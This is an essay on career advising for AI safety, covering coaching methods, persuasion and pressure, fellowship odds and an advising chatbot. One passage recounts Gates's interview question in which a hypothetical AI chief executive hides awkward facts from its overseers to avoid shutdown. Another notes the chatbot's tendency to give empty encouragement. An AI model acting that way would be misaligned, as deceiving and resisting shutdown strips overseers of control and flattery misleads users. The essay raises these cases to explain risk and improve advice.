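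Universities teach the method to people who are not professional careers advisers. Prosper's *A template for holding a career conversation* introduces TGROW to academics at the University of Liverpool who supervise postdocs and may feel they ought to know all the answers. In an accompanying handout, *A Coaching Approach to Career Conversations* (2023), Prosper calls the shorter GROW sequence "a tool (not a strait jacket)" and has the postdoc come up with the solutions.

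That last idea works less well for a newcomer to AI safety. People can't brainstorm options they have never heard of, and they can't weigh a fellowship properly if they don't know how many applicants it turns away. An adviser who only asks questions withholds the most useful thing they have, which is their knowledge of the field. The Local Career Advice Network therefore has advisers add suggestions at the options stage, to widen the advisee's choices rather than narrow them. It is harder to say when an adviser should ask, advise or challenge. An organiser from EA Geneva raised this question in the document, and nobody had answered it.

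A coaching structure does not prevent steering either. In the same document, Alex HT describes Student Career Mentoring, a scheme that gave students a series of calls, including one about which problems to work on. Mentors tried to make sure that students understood the arguments for longtermism and other views, had time to think and got replies to their objections. If students still disagreed, that was fine. This is a fair way to teach a controversial idea. But Alex also thought that much apparent resistance to longtermism came from hearing it presented badly, and a mentor who believes that may take every objection as a sign that more explanation is needed.

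Advisers at 80,000 Hours also prepare questions. One who has spoken to about 1,400 people uses a long list that starts with the advisee's present job, default plan and obstacles, then covers money, location and which preference the person would give up first. Later questions are about values, including whether the advisee thinks future people matter and accepts the case for worrying about human extinction. The adviser follows up by asking what would change the person's mind, or why they hold a belief. People often make surprising progress just by answering aloud, because they notice their own motives and the gaps in their plans.

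These lists are prompts, and advisers are free to ignore them. Porteous has described the job as very autonomous and said that 80,000 Hours hires people it trusts to respond sensibly to an individual's situation, "not people who can learn a script". However, Porteous expects advisers to mention when they think colleagues would disagree with their advice. This helps the advisee, who would otherwise mistake one person's opinion for the organisation's.

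An adviser can steer someone by using judgement as well as by following a script. In its 2026 job advert, 80,000 Hours asked for people who can work out, during the call, which introduction or challenge is most likely to change what the advisee does next. A good adviser would use this skill to help an undecided person act, but it would work equally well on someone who had been right to hesitate. Outsiders also cannot inspect an adviser's judgement, whereas anyone can read Thomas's guide and object to a line in it.

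### Putting the argument openly

Gates took a more direct approach in the 2022 interviews with AI researchers. The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates later explained in a comment that they were built around three questions, asked in a fixed order, with free discussion of the replies.

The first question was whether and when AI would become general enough to do any human job, such as running a company. Gates introduced it with a short speech about the previous decade of progress and the money and talent going into the field. He acknowledged that researchers might hit a limit and need a new approach.

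The second asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people and not run out of money. Designers would have to turn such wishes into mathematics, which they find hard.

The third concerned shutdown. Suppose the AI chief executive needs human approval and notices that its plans fail when people switch it off. It might then write a one-page memo that leaves out the awkward facts. Gates stressed that this does not require a survival instinct. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of that argument.

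The original invitation left out AI safety, but this part of the method is transparent. The researcher hears a complete argument, knows it is an argument, and is asked directly to assess it. Someone who thinks the second step is wrong can say so. In a chain of Socratic questions, by contrast, the person may not see the conclusion until they have agreed to most of the steps leading to it.

Gates's version still favours one side. All three questions lead towards concern, and none asks for the best reason to think the danger is small. Gates also kept adding to the opening speeches to answer common objections before anyone raised them. This improved the explanations, but it meant that a researcher who might never have considered the subject faced a case Gates had refined over dozens of earlier conversations. An adviser who borrows the method could add a fourth question: "What do you think is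 the strongest reply to all this?"

In the post that accompanied the *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates warned fieldbuilders against treating researchers as a crowd of easily influenced young people. Established people have worked-out views, so changing their minds takes real dialogue. Gates also believed that the relationship between the two people affects how open the conversation is, regardless of how good the arguments are. This is a reason for advisers to be friendly, and for advisees to wait a day or two before acting on a conversation they enjoyed, because liking an adviser doesn't make the adviser's claims about AI more likely to be true.

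### Drawing out a person's own reasons

Gates compared the interviews with therapy, and the comparison fits motivational interviewing quite closely. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed this counselling method for people who are ambivalent about a change, at first mainly heavy drinkers. Lecturing these clients tends to backfire, because when the counsellor argues for giving up drink, the client argues for carrying on and ends up more attached to those arguments.

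The counsellor therefore tries to get the client to make the case for change. They ask open questions, repeat back what they have understood, and ask for more whenever the client says something in favour of changing. A typical technique is to ask how important the change is on a scale from 0 to 10. If the client answers five, the counsellor asks why it isn't a three, because answering that requires reasons the change matters, whereas "why not a seven?" would prompt reasons it doesn't.

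Motivational interviewing has a modest effect. Brad Lundahl and colleagues pooled 119 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (2010), most of them about drinking, smoking, drugs, gambling or health habits. The average benefit was 0.28 standard deviations when compared with weak alternatives, such as a waiting list or a leaflet, which means the average person who had motivational interviewing did better than about 61% of those who had not. The difference was only 0.09 standard deviations when compared with other specific treatments, too small to distinguish from chance.

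These results don't transfer easily to careers. Most heavy drinkers would be healthier if they drank less, and many already want to. Nobody can say with the same confidence that a particular biologist should move into AI safety. A method that reliably strengthened people's commitment to a career change would do so whether or not the change suited them.

In the third edition of *Motivational Interviewing* (2013), Miller and Rollnick advise that the more personally invested a counsellor is in an outcome, the less appropriate it is to selectively draw out arguments for it. Doing so is clearly wrong if that investment may conflict with the client's interests, and also wrong if the invested counsellor has coercive power over the client. For some decisions, such as whether to donate a kidney, they recommend staying neutral by giving equal attention to the reasons for and against.

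Many AI safety advisers have such an investment, and some also have influence over introductions or grants (see the previous section), which is a kind of power, though it falls short of coercion. By Miller and Rollnick's standard, they should not selectively draw out the person's reasons for change. The listening skills remain useful, and the scale question becomes fair if the adviser asks both why the person chose a five rather than a three and why they didn't choose a seven.

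### The dispute over scripts

The best-known criticism of prepared wording is in Theo Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022). Among other complaints about pressure in student groups, Hawking objected to organisers who introduce people to EA by reading from a script. Hawking argued that people are less inclined to listen if they know that somebody wrote the speech to convert as many listeners as possible. One of Hawking's friends would "run far" from any group that recited someone else's words at them, even if its beliefs seemed harmless.

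Some readers thought this meant that organisers were reading scripts aloud in private conversations. Commenters clarified that the scripts were for introductory talks and small-group discussions, and that the organisations supplying them encouraged speakers to adapt the text. One reader then saw nothing wrong with a standard talk, especially if the speaker makes it clear that EA is a global movement and not just a group at that university. Hawking's post is therefore poor evidence that advisers recite scripts in one-on-ones. A more relevant remark in the post comes from another friend, who used "too EA" to describe anything that seems to invite you to choose for yourself while pushing you one way. A list of well-chosen questions can do that even if the adviser doesn't follow a script.

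Scripts also have a good argument in their favour, because a standard text makes sure that the speaker covers the caveats. Messinger's suggested wording for group talks does this (see the previous section). New organisers who improvise will probably remember the exciting parts, but they may forget to mention that experts disagree about the risk, that many applicants never get a job in the field, or that a particular figure is a guess. The writer of a script can still leave these things out on purpose.

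Advisers should probably script the caveats and improvise the rest of the conversation. Before a one-on-one, an adviser could write down four or five things the advisee must hear wherever the conversation goes, such as the adviser's own view, how competitive the jobs are, the best objection to the advice and who else to ask. Advisees are unlikely to mind if these points sound slightly rehearsed.

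James, a fieldbuilder at the Global Challenges Project, which supplied groups with a ready-made talk, agreed with Hawking's advice. In a long reply, James told organisers that their job was to give people a chance to hear the ideas, not to make anyone an effective altruist. James thought that organisers who accept that some people will disagree find it easier to help others make up their own minds, and that those in a hurry slip into persuading. James used to do this, arguing back unconvincingly and wondering why people weren't persuaded.

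### One conversation held two ways

Suppose Sam, the student who borrowed *Superintelligence*, accepts Ana's invitation to coffee. Sam studies statistics, spent last summer with a team that models the spread of malaria, and is about to apply for a master's degree in epidemiology.

In the first version, Ana has already decided that Sam should apply for a summer fellowship in AI safety. Ana asks whether it is better to help more people than fewer, and Sam agrees. Ana asks whether people who will be born in a hundred years matter as much as people alive today, and Sam thinks so. "Then wouldn't a danger to all of them matter more than malaria?" Ana asks. Sam supposes it would. Ana brings up the book and asks whether Sam can rule out the danger it describes. Sam can't. "So does it make sense to start with epidemiology?" Ana asks. Sam says maybe not, and Ana opens the fellowship's application page.

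Ana has been polite and made no false claims, but has not asked how likely the danger is, whether a statistics student could do much about it, or what Sam would be giving up. Ana's case rests almost entirely on Sam's failure to rule something out, and few people can rule out much in a casual conversation. Ana has also learned nothing about Sam's summer with the malaria team, the best available evidence of what Sam is good at.

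In the second version, Ana starts by asking what Sam would like from the half hour. Sam wants to know whether the master's would make it harder to work on AI later. Ana doesn't know, but writes down that one of the PhD students might. Then Ana asks about the summer. Sam most liked seeing a forecast change where a charity sent its bed nets. Sam found the book's argument hard to dismiss but couldn't see what anyone was supposed to do about it.

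"I think there's useful work to do, and I'd put AI ahead of malaria," says Ana. "But you've watched your work help people, and I can't promise you that in AI safety." Ana asks what would change Sam's mind in either direction. Sam would take AI more seriously after seeing a project where a statistician had made a difference, but would probably choose malaria if that team offered a job. They agree that Sam will speak to the PhD student and the old team, and send off the master's application in the meantime.

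Ana states an opinion more bluntly in the second version than in the first, so an adviser can have an open conversation without being neutral. It is open if the other person could still choose to work on malaria, and if Ana would then still think the half hour was worthwhile. The practical drawback for Ana is that a group that counts fellowship applications would record the first meeting as a success and the second as achieving little.

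### Knowledge, practice and observation

The second conversation is harder to hold. Ana had to admit what she didn't know, present the other side's case fairly and leave some silence. Advisers learn these skills in very different ways, depending on who they work for.

Student organisers often begin with little experience. In 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups, asked that each new university group in its accelerator programme have at least one organiser who had spent about 25 hours with EA ideas. Staff regarded this as a minimum and did further screening. Twenty-five hours is enough to learn to explain what a reading group does, but it is little preparation for advising someone on whether to leave a degree, and hardly any of that time has to be about careers.

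In *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers*, McCurdy tells organisers "You are not a teacher" and "You are a fellow explorer." McCurdy warns them not to evangelise and says that when they can't answer a question, they should admit it and offer to look for an answer. They should also spend at least a fifth of their time learning, because an organiser who is honest but knows nothing is little help to anyone. One reader replied that organisers were already too humble. Newcomers who ask about a topic often want to know what people in EA think of it, and there may be a clear answer. An organiser can follow both pieces of advice by reporting what most people in the movement believe, explaining why, and admitting to not having checked it.

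Thomas suggests over-preparing for the first five to ten conversations and reviewing each one afterwards. The Local Career Advice Network also suggests writing short notes on what went well and badly, finding a mentor, joining a circle of peers and getting feedback from advisees. One commenter on Thomas's guide gives an example of such a review. The commenter struggled to build rapport fast enough for people to disagree, especially when that meant admitting something awkward, such as dreading giving up a career they had spent years working towards. Looking back, the commenter noticed that waiting for an answer had sometimes helped, and that some friendly talks had turned into philosophy debates.

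Self-review can miss a conversation that went badly, however. In the first version of Ana's meeting, Sam agreed with everything and left politely, so Ana could easily have recorded it as a success. A colleague watching might have spotted the problem within five minutes. A group can get this kind of feedback with little effort by having a second organiser sit in, if the advisee agrees, or by having organisers practise on a friend who plays a well-informed sceptic.

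80,000 Hours tests its advisers much more thoroughly, though mostly before it hires them. In an earlier hiring round, Porteous expected candidates to go through a screening call, a work test of two to four hours and an interview. Those with at least an even chance of an offer would then do a trial of two to five days, in person if possible. The 2026 process was likely to include a multi-day assessment too, along with a work test, a live advising session with a current adviser, or both. Few people get through. In its update for the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours reported three multi-day assessments in the last quarter and one new adviser signed so far.

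80,000 Hours now seems to ask for more specialised knowledge too. Porteous had described advising as a generalist job, open to people with no professional background in a priority area, and had picked up most of the necessary context from the organisation's podcast. By 2026, 80,000 Hours wanted advisers whom a specialist in at least one field would take seriously. It also wanted them to know two or three narrower topics, within a year, well enough to challenge senior people who work on them. This makes sense as the audience gets more experienced, because a civil servant with fifteen years in the job is more likely than a student to notice weak advice about AI policy.

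Porteous estimated that an adviser spends about an hour a day preparing for roughly three hours of calls. According to the job advert, an adviser's manager can't sit in on every call, so advisers must report it themselves when one goes badly. An adviser who knows they argued too hard will probably do so, but one who steered an advisee smoothly and thought the call went well won't see anything to report. Reviewing a few randomly chosen calls, with the advisees' permission, would catch some of these cases.

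### AdvisorBot

In late 2025, 80,000 Hours' advising team launched a test version of a chatbot, AdvisorBot, to help people prepare for calls, explore jobs and get career advice. In *Personalised career advice*, 80,000 Hours tells newcomers to start with the bot and apply for a human adviser when they want to go deeper. The bot can search for jobs, remember what users have told it, offer a career quiz and send unprompted emails, for instance about application deadlines. There is no waiting list, and users can talk to it for as long as they like.

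The developers worked on a fault that human advisers share, which is telling everyone they would be a great fit. As Addison explained in *AI Uplift for Careers*, they test the bot on invented users who correctly suspect that a job is beyond them for now, and check that it doesn't respond with empty encouragement. A student group could usefully try the same scenarios on its own volunteers. Addison did not mention a similar test for steering, which would check whether the bot respects a user's good reasons for staying in another cause.

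A sample chat on the 80,000 Hours advising page shows why such a test would be worthwhile. A biology graduate wants to do research that matters. The bot suggests biosecurity, one of the organisation's priority areas, and offers to show what that path looks like. It asks which problems seem most important to the graduate only after the graduate asks whether there are other options. The suggestion is sensible and the bot readily backs off, but a coach using TGROW would have started with that question. A less confident graduate might never have learned that there were other options.

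Users seem to like the bot. Addison and colleagues reported an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 from 911 responses. The request for a rating appears after the bot's fourth message, so the average excludes anyone who gave up sooner, and users can't know by then whether the advice was any good.

Although 80,000 Hours describes the bot as "trained on our research", Addison explained that the team does no extra training. The underlying model, Claude Fable, was already trained on much of the organisation's published material, and the team adds instructions and has it search for content when details or recent changes matter. Users should therefore check important facts on the website. The advising page says that the bot is experimental and not human, and that its answers may not represent the organisation's views. It also warns that administrators may review conversations, which users should know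 before they share anything private.

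## Advising for or against a move into AI safety

Most advisees eventually ask whether they should go into AI safety. A sound answer includes the adviser's reasons for favouring the field and the strongest reasons against it. It also covers how well the work suits the advisee, their chance of getting a role, what they would have to give up to try, and the best thing they could do outside the field. Advisers who hope to recruit people usually have their reasons for favouring the field ready. They need more preparation to assess an advisee's chances and what the attempt would require them to give up, and newcomers can rarely work these out alone.

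### Reasons, objections and fit

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argued for working in AI safety in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026). He compared the arrival of advanced AI to an Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and thought losing control of AI was probably among the most important and neglected risks. He also said that organisations need managers, accountants, writers and policy staff as well as researchers.

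Some informed people reject parts of this case. Some expect AI to progress more slowly or pose smaller risks. Others think AI safety work has done more harm than good so far, for instance by advertising how profitable AI could be. 80,000 Hours described its own decision to focus on AI as "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

Newcomers are less likely to hear that one more researcher may not add much, which could make someone doubt that the field needs them even if they accept every argument about the danger. Kairos and Constellation, two fieldbuilding organisations, argue in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) that each additional researcher now adds less, especially outside the top 10% of research talent. They also think AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. They were launching a programme for non-researchers at the time, so they had a reason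 to stress this, but employers have said something similar. For MATS, a research fellowship, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. He found that organisations expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years.

An adviser can explain what selectors look for, though half an hour is too short to judge fit. MATS published its scoring for summer 2026 in *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). On its main research track, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS then cut the research marks by 40% for people whose experience was distant from the projects they wanted to join. A good biologist could therefore lose up to a fifth of the total marks because their research was in a distant field. This suggests doing a small, relevant project before spending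 a month on applications.

### The odds of an offer

MATS received 2,203 applications for that summer and made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%, down from 33% in summer 2022. Pivotal, a similar fellowship, typically accepts around 3% of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, puts the acceptance rate at many technical fellowships below 3%.

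Figures for jobs are scarcer, and people probably repeat the extreme ones. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) mentions one job that attracted 670 applications. The paper draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. According to Kairos and Constellation, research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs can attract hundreds of applicants but hardly any suitable ones.

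| Opening | Applications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, summer 2026 (MATS) | 2,203 | 126 offers (5.7%) |
| Pivotal fellowship (Pivotal) | Not stated | About 3% accepted |
| A special projects post (*New talent is coming to AI safety*) | 670 | One post (0.15%) |
| Typical non-research posts (Kairos and Constellation) | Hundreds | Often 0–5 people who meet the core requirements |

Applicants' chances vary widely around these averages. At MATS, about 6.4% of people who chose the empirical research track got an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for compute infrastructure, though applicants could choose several tracks. Of the 804 people who reached the stage where mentors choose, 16% got an offer, so an advisee who narrowly missed out there has much better prospects than one who failed the first screen. Some applicants also succeed without the expected background.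 *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is by someone who won a place for autumn 2026 with no machine-learning experience on their CV.

Completing a fellowship does not guarantee a job in AI safety. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were clearly open to people early in their careers and 46% had senior titles, though most of the other titles gave no sign of seniority. The count also misses jobs that organisations fill through their contacts. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs* (2026) covers three years of AI safety and security posts on the 80,000 Hours job board, or about 1,200 a year across all levels. Research fellowships alone expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026.

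### How a field can be short of people and reject most applicants

Organisations that complain of a shortage usually want a particular kind of person. Kairos and Constellation say the hardest posts to fill are those running programmes and organisations, and they want candidates who already know AI safety well. Few people train for this work. By their figures, non-research fellowships offer about 300 places a year. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of a policy fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy institute, drew thousands of applications, while the institute's advert for someone to help run the fellowship drew only a few qualified applicants.

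A shortage of senior people also leads organisations to reject junior applicants, and more applications from beginners do nothing to fix that shortage. Teichman found that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Organisations without spare supervisors therefore hire people who need almost no help and turn away promising beginners, even when there is money to pay them.

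Hiring methods make it harder to get a job in AI safety. One senior professional interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person, and some struggle to interpret experience from outside the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that reviewers with thousands of applications can spend little time on each, so good candidates may be rejected partly by chance. Several fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for.

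Some job seekers have a simpler explanation, that the field has too many applicants and too little money. This fits the situation of junior researchers quite well, but it is a weaker explanation when an organisation has the salary ready and still leaves the post empty for months.

An adviser who tells someone that the field needs people should also say, in the same conversation, that it rejects most applicants. The adviser should name the roles that are hard to fill and say how far the advisee is from being able to do one. Otherwise the advisee may reasonably take "we need people like you" to mean that somebody is likely to hire them.

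*Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026) describes a freelance web designer who booked calls with Probably Good and AI Safety Quest. The advisers confirmed that the field needed the designer's skills, although the designer rarely saw such jobs advertised. They suggested volunteering and taking a course. Six months later, the designer had almost finished two substantial unpaid projects and had some promising leads but no confirmed paid work. The advice may still prove right, but organisations that could use someone's skills will not necessarily pay for them. An adviser who has evidence only that the skills would be useful should say so before someone spends half a year on unpaid work.

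### Whether an application is worth the time

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* includes a calculator for people put off by the odds. The calculator multiplies the chance of an offer by how much better the fellowship would be than the alternative, adds £10 for what the applicant learns by applying, and subtracts the value of their time.

In one of Pivotal's examples, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of getting the fellowship. It pays £7,500, the student values its other benefits at £8,000, and they would otherwise earn £3,000 from part-time work. The expected gain is 2% of £12,500, or £250. Adding the £10 and subtracting £80 for the four hours spent applying leaves £180, so applying makes sense. In another example, an early-career professional has a 10% chance but would give up £16,000 in salary. They value the other benefits at £10,000 and the three hours they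 spend applying at £180, so they would lose about £20 by applying. If they finish the application in two hours, they would gain about £40.

The result depends heavily on the value of those other benefits, which include the good that the applicant expects to do. Pivotal suggests that someone who considers AI safety the most pressing problem might value this at tens of thousands of pounds. If the professional raises the figure from £10,000 to £30,000, the loss of £20 becomes a gain of nearly £2,000. The advisee should choose this figure, because an adviser who supplies it has in effect made the decision.

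One discouraged applicant replied that people who are already applying as much as they can would otherwise spend the time on another application, perhaps one with better odds. They added that most rejections come without feedback and that a string of them is demoralising. Pivotal answered that people who hate applying can put a higher price on their time, perhaps £200 an hour. That helps with a single application, but the calculator assesses each application separately, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the tenth rejection may hurt more than the first.

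The time needed to apply for a fellowship varies a great deal. Pivotal says its main form takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant reports spending 22 hours on MATS, including 13 on questions from individual mentors and three on a work test, and getting no offer. Some of that work could be reused because other fellowships ask similar questions.

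### A worked example: ten applications

The software engineer from the previous section's coaching example, here called Jo, has four months of savings, a partner who can't move to another city and one rejected application. Jo could ask for security work at their current firm. Suppose Jo instead applies to ten fellowships, with a 5% chance of getting into each, an illustrative figure close to the MATS average.

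If the outcomes are independent, ten applications with a 5% chance of success each give about a 40% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.95¹⁰). At Pivotal's 3%, the chance would be 26%.

Jo's chances at the ten programmes are probably not independent, because Jo sends much the same CV to all of them. As the discouraged applicant argued, a few strong candidates may have a good chance everywhere while most have almost none. Jo doesn't know which group they belong to. The groups in the table below are invented, and the average chance per application is 5% in every row.

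| Illustrative assumption | At least one offer from ten | Chance at the eleventh after ten rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 5% chance each time, independently | 40% | 5% |
| Half of applicants have a 10% chance each time, the rest none | 33% | 2.6% |
| One in five has a 25% chance each time, the rest none | 19% | 0.3% |
| All programmes make the same decision | 5% | 0% |

The last column shows why Jo needs a date for reviewing the plan. If rejections are correlated, each one is evidence that the next application will fail too, and after ten Jo should think again before sending an eleventh. Jo should also consider the stage at which each application failed, applying again after several near misses but changing course after ten early rejections. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) distinguishes people who just missed a place from those who need more training,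 applied to the wrong track or are unlikely to get in, and also mentions people with visa, location or money problems.

Accepting an offer would also cost Jo income. For summer 2026, MATS paid $15,000 for 12 weeks and covered housing, meals and travel. If Jo earns $120,000 a year (an invented figure), 12 weeks' salary is about $27,700, so Jo would give up about $12,700 before tax. Free housing would save little, because Jo would still be paying rent at home. Most fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, for which MATS offered $7,680 a month in autumn 2026. Continuing for six months would cost Jo about another $13,900.

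Jo shouldn't resign before getting an offer. Four months of savings would run out halfway through a hiring process like the eight-month one above. Someone with debts would run out of money sooner, and someone whose visa depends on their employer could lose the right to stay in the country. MATS accepts all nationalities and helps with US visas, but some government posts require citizenship or security clearance, and policy work often means living in Washington or Brussels. Jo's partner can't move, so Jo should first check how many of the ten fellowships allow remote work. If only four do, the 40% falls to 19% even on the most favourable assumption.

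The security job looks like a good alternative. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, nearly half the posts at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security skills, and few programmes teach them. Jo would keep a full salary and might become a stronger candidate, although AI may change security work too. An adviser could put all this to Jo in about a minute:

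> I'd apply, but I wouldn't resign yet. I think AI is the most important problem you could work on, but people I respect think the risk is smaller than I do, and the field may not need many more junior researchers. You're a strong engineer, but you haven't done any research, so I'd guess your chances are a bit below the average of about one in twenty. I'd apply to the four remote programmes and spend no more than forty hours on it in total. I'd also ask for the security work now, because it's a good job even if you never go into AI safety. I'd like us to look at this again on 1 June. If nobody has interviewed you by then, I'd stop applying for a year.

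Jo might disagree with any part of this, and can see which part to question. The adviser has also committed to changing the advice if a particular result occurs, which makes it harder to answer every rejection by recommending one more application.

### Moving now or waiting

Advisers who think advanced AI is close often want people to move quickly. In May 2026, Todd told Qureshi that some of the forecasters with the best records saw a 10% chance that AI would automate AI research that year. Todd also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. If Clark is right, someone who starts work in 2029 may arrive after companies and governments have made the most important decisions.

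There are other arguments for moving early. A commenter on a 2023 post about PhDs estimated that the field was growing by more than 40% a year, which shrinks each person's contribution. By the commenter's estimate, an extra year of work in 2023 could be worth three to ten times as much as one a decade later. Research also has to happen in order, so a hundred people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten years.

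Alex Lawsen's *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) argues for patience. Lawsen, then an 80,000 Hours adviser, warned against treating a median forecast as a definite arrival date. At the time, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the forecasting site Metaculus was July 2027, but its users saw a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. Excluding that 9%, a six-year delay would keep 41/91, or 45%, of a career's expected value, even if all work became worthless once AGI arrived. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it made the person a little more than twice as effective.

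The same calculation with Clark's forecast makes waiting look worse. A student who delays until the end of 2028 has a 40% chance of arriving in time, so the degree would have to make them 2.5 times as effective to justify the delay. Few degrees do that for someone who could already get the job they want, but many do for someone who couldn't get it otherwise. The calculation overstates how much is lost by waiting, because people will probably still have useful work to do after AI starts automating research.

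Lawsen also pointed out that PhD students do research while they study, and that it is easier to leave a PhD than to get back into one. A student who asked for career advice online faced a similar decision about leaving a master's degree. They had funding, expected to finish within months, and estimated a 20–40% chance of never getting the funding back if they left. When a degree is that close to finished, a good argument for working on AI safety is not necessarily a good argument for leaving. But Lawsen thought it was a mistake to start a PhD without first checking whether the career requires one.

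The right timing also depends on what someone can do today. Todd's examples were a new graduate, who may have more influence in ten years, and a senior government official, who may have more now. Todd also said that people without an AI background could move into operations, communications or policy roles within a couple of months. Some do, but advisers tend to remember those who succeeded. Seven of the 18 professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* no longer felt that they could sustain the effort of trying. Most of the interviewees came forward after an earlier article about hiring problems, so they may have had more trouble than usual. Even so, an adviser should not promise anyone a job in two months.

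An adviser can present both sides by saying whose forecast they are using and when that person made it, then asking what the advisee would do if AI transformed the economy by 2029 and what they would do if progress stalled for twenty years. A plan that holds up reasonably well in both cases is better than one that depends on when the transformation happens. The adviser should also separate how urgent the problem is from how urgent the decision is. For example, if a fellowship closes on Friday, the advisee needs to decide about the fellowship by then but can take longer to decide about a degree.

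### When to refer someone, and when not to

The Centre for Effective Altruism warns group organisers that unsuitable career advice can do harm. According to 80,000 Hours, an adviser may, for example, lead someone to leave more useful work, or put off a capable person with advice that doesn't suit them.

80,000 Hours thinks bad outcomes are much rarer than good ones, partly because people tend to notice when advice doesn't fit. They probably do notice when the advice is about their skills or family, but newcomers are less able to spot mistakes about an unfamiliar job market. People whom bad advice drives away also rarely answer surveys.

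Advisers should refer an advisee to someone else when they don't know the relevant field or can't be fair about the choice. Someone committed to animal welfare needs an adviser who knows animal charities. A professional with fifteen years' experience may do better with Successif than with a student organiser. If the adviser badly wants a particular answer, a second opinion from someone outside AI safety is useful even if the first adviser knows more.

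Other questions need a specialist. An immigration lawyer should advise on whether Jo can leave a sponsored job, and a debt adviser on whether someone can manage on a stipend. For a government career, the specialist could be someone who has worked in that government, since Teichman's interviewees said people learn much about how institutions work only by working in them. If fear about AI is stopping someone from sleeping or studying, they should see a doctor or therapist before making career plans.

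Referrals work better when the adviser checks that the other person has time, and an introduction to someone who has agreed to talk helps more than a list of links. In 2026, a former Google employee invited laid-off workers to discuss AI safety and got 27 bookings in a day. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* (2026) recounts that many callers needed an introduction to the whole field, and that lists of resources and job boards overwhelmed them. Existing coaching services seemed to have little capacity and specific entry criteria. One call went well because a local organiser from New York joined it, but the host didn't know where to send a caller from Boston.

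Some people don't need a referral, perhaps because they already have a good plan or have heard the case for AI safety and decided against it. Others have had too many referrals. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* found that almost half the rejection letters it examined recommended BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, and that this frustrates people who have already taken them. If an advisee has finished the courses, applied widely and never got past the first stage, the adviser should be willing to recommend that they stop trying to enter the field for now, and help them choose the best job outside it.

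## Pressure and how to avoid it

An advisee can get sound advice and still find it hard to say no. Pressure is anything other than the adviser's reasons that makes it hard to disagree or refuse. A frightening argument about AI counts as pressure only if the listener suspects that they will lose a friend, a grant or the adviser's good opinion by rejecting it.

Most published accounts of pressure come from members of EA and AI safety student groups. They usually describe a whole term, conference or retreat that included one-on-ones, so it is hard to tell how much any single conversation contributed to the pressure.

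### What people have reported

An advert for a one-on-one put off Theo Hawking, the critic of scripted talks. In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, Hawking recalls arriving at university having known about EA for years. The local group offered students a walk with a committee member, who would talk about EA and give career advice. Every society was trying to look friendly, but this one seemed to be trying too hard and reminded Hawking of student religious groups. Hawking then heard other students claim that EA wanted to trick people into signing away their future income, and stayed away. Later Hawking got to know some older members who never tried to convert anyone, and gradually took on some of their outlook. Hawking never went on the walk, so this account is evidence about the invitation and the rumours, but not about how committee members behaved.

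Hawking also talked to recruiters. One community builder admitted that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves. The remark is second-hand and hypothetical, and "kind of" suggests some unease. Still, the community builder wanted the result whether or not the student would have chosen it after thinking it over, and most students would want to know that before agreeing to meet.

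*University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) gives a fuller account. Dave wrote it just after resigning as president of Columbia University's EA group. Three months after he got involved, he flew to San Francisco for an EA conference, had about thirty one-on-ones, and went on to a retreat for community builders. He loved the conference but felt lost at the retreat, where he nodded at ideas he had never heard of and occasionally said "that makes sense". After each one-on-one there, he knew he shouldn't change his mind too much, but almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home convinced. After several months and some rereading of EA's critics, he decided that he had fallen for it.

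By then Dave was doing much the same to other people. He asked five students on an introductory course which problem was most pressing, and two said AI safety, though neither had a background in AI. He pushed those two to apply for conferences and workshops and did not follow up with the three who chose climate change or global health. He also hosted a retreat and felt he had failed because nobody left convinced.

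Dave admits he wrote in an aggressive tone and knows other universities only through their organisers. He also suspects he overestimates how much course leaders influence people, since those who stay often held similar views already. One reader thought two students out of five was weak evidence of groupthink. But another organiser described an almost identical experience at a different university, where members who put AI safety first found it easier to get recognition and funding. That organiser felt sure they could get money from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) by pretending to agree, but never tested this because they weren't willing to lie.

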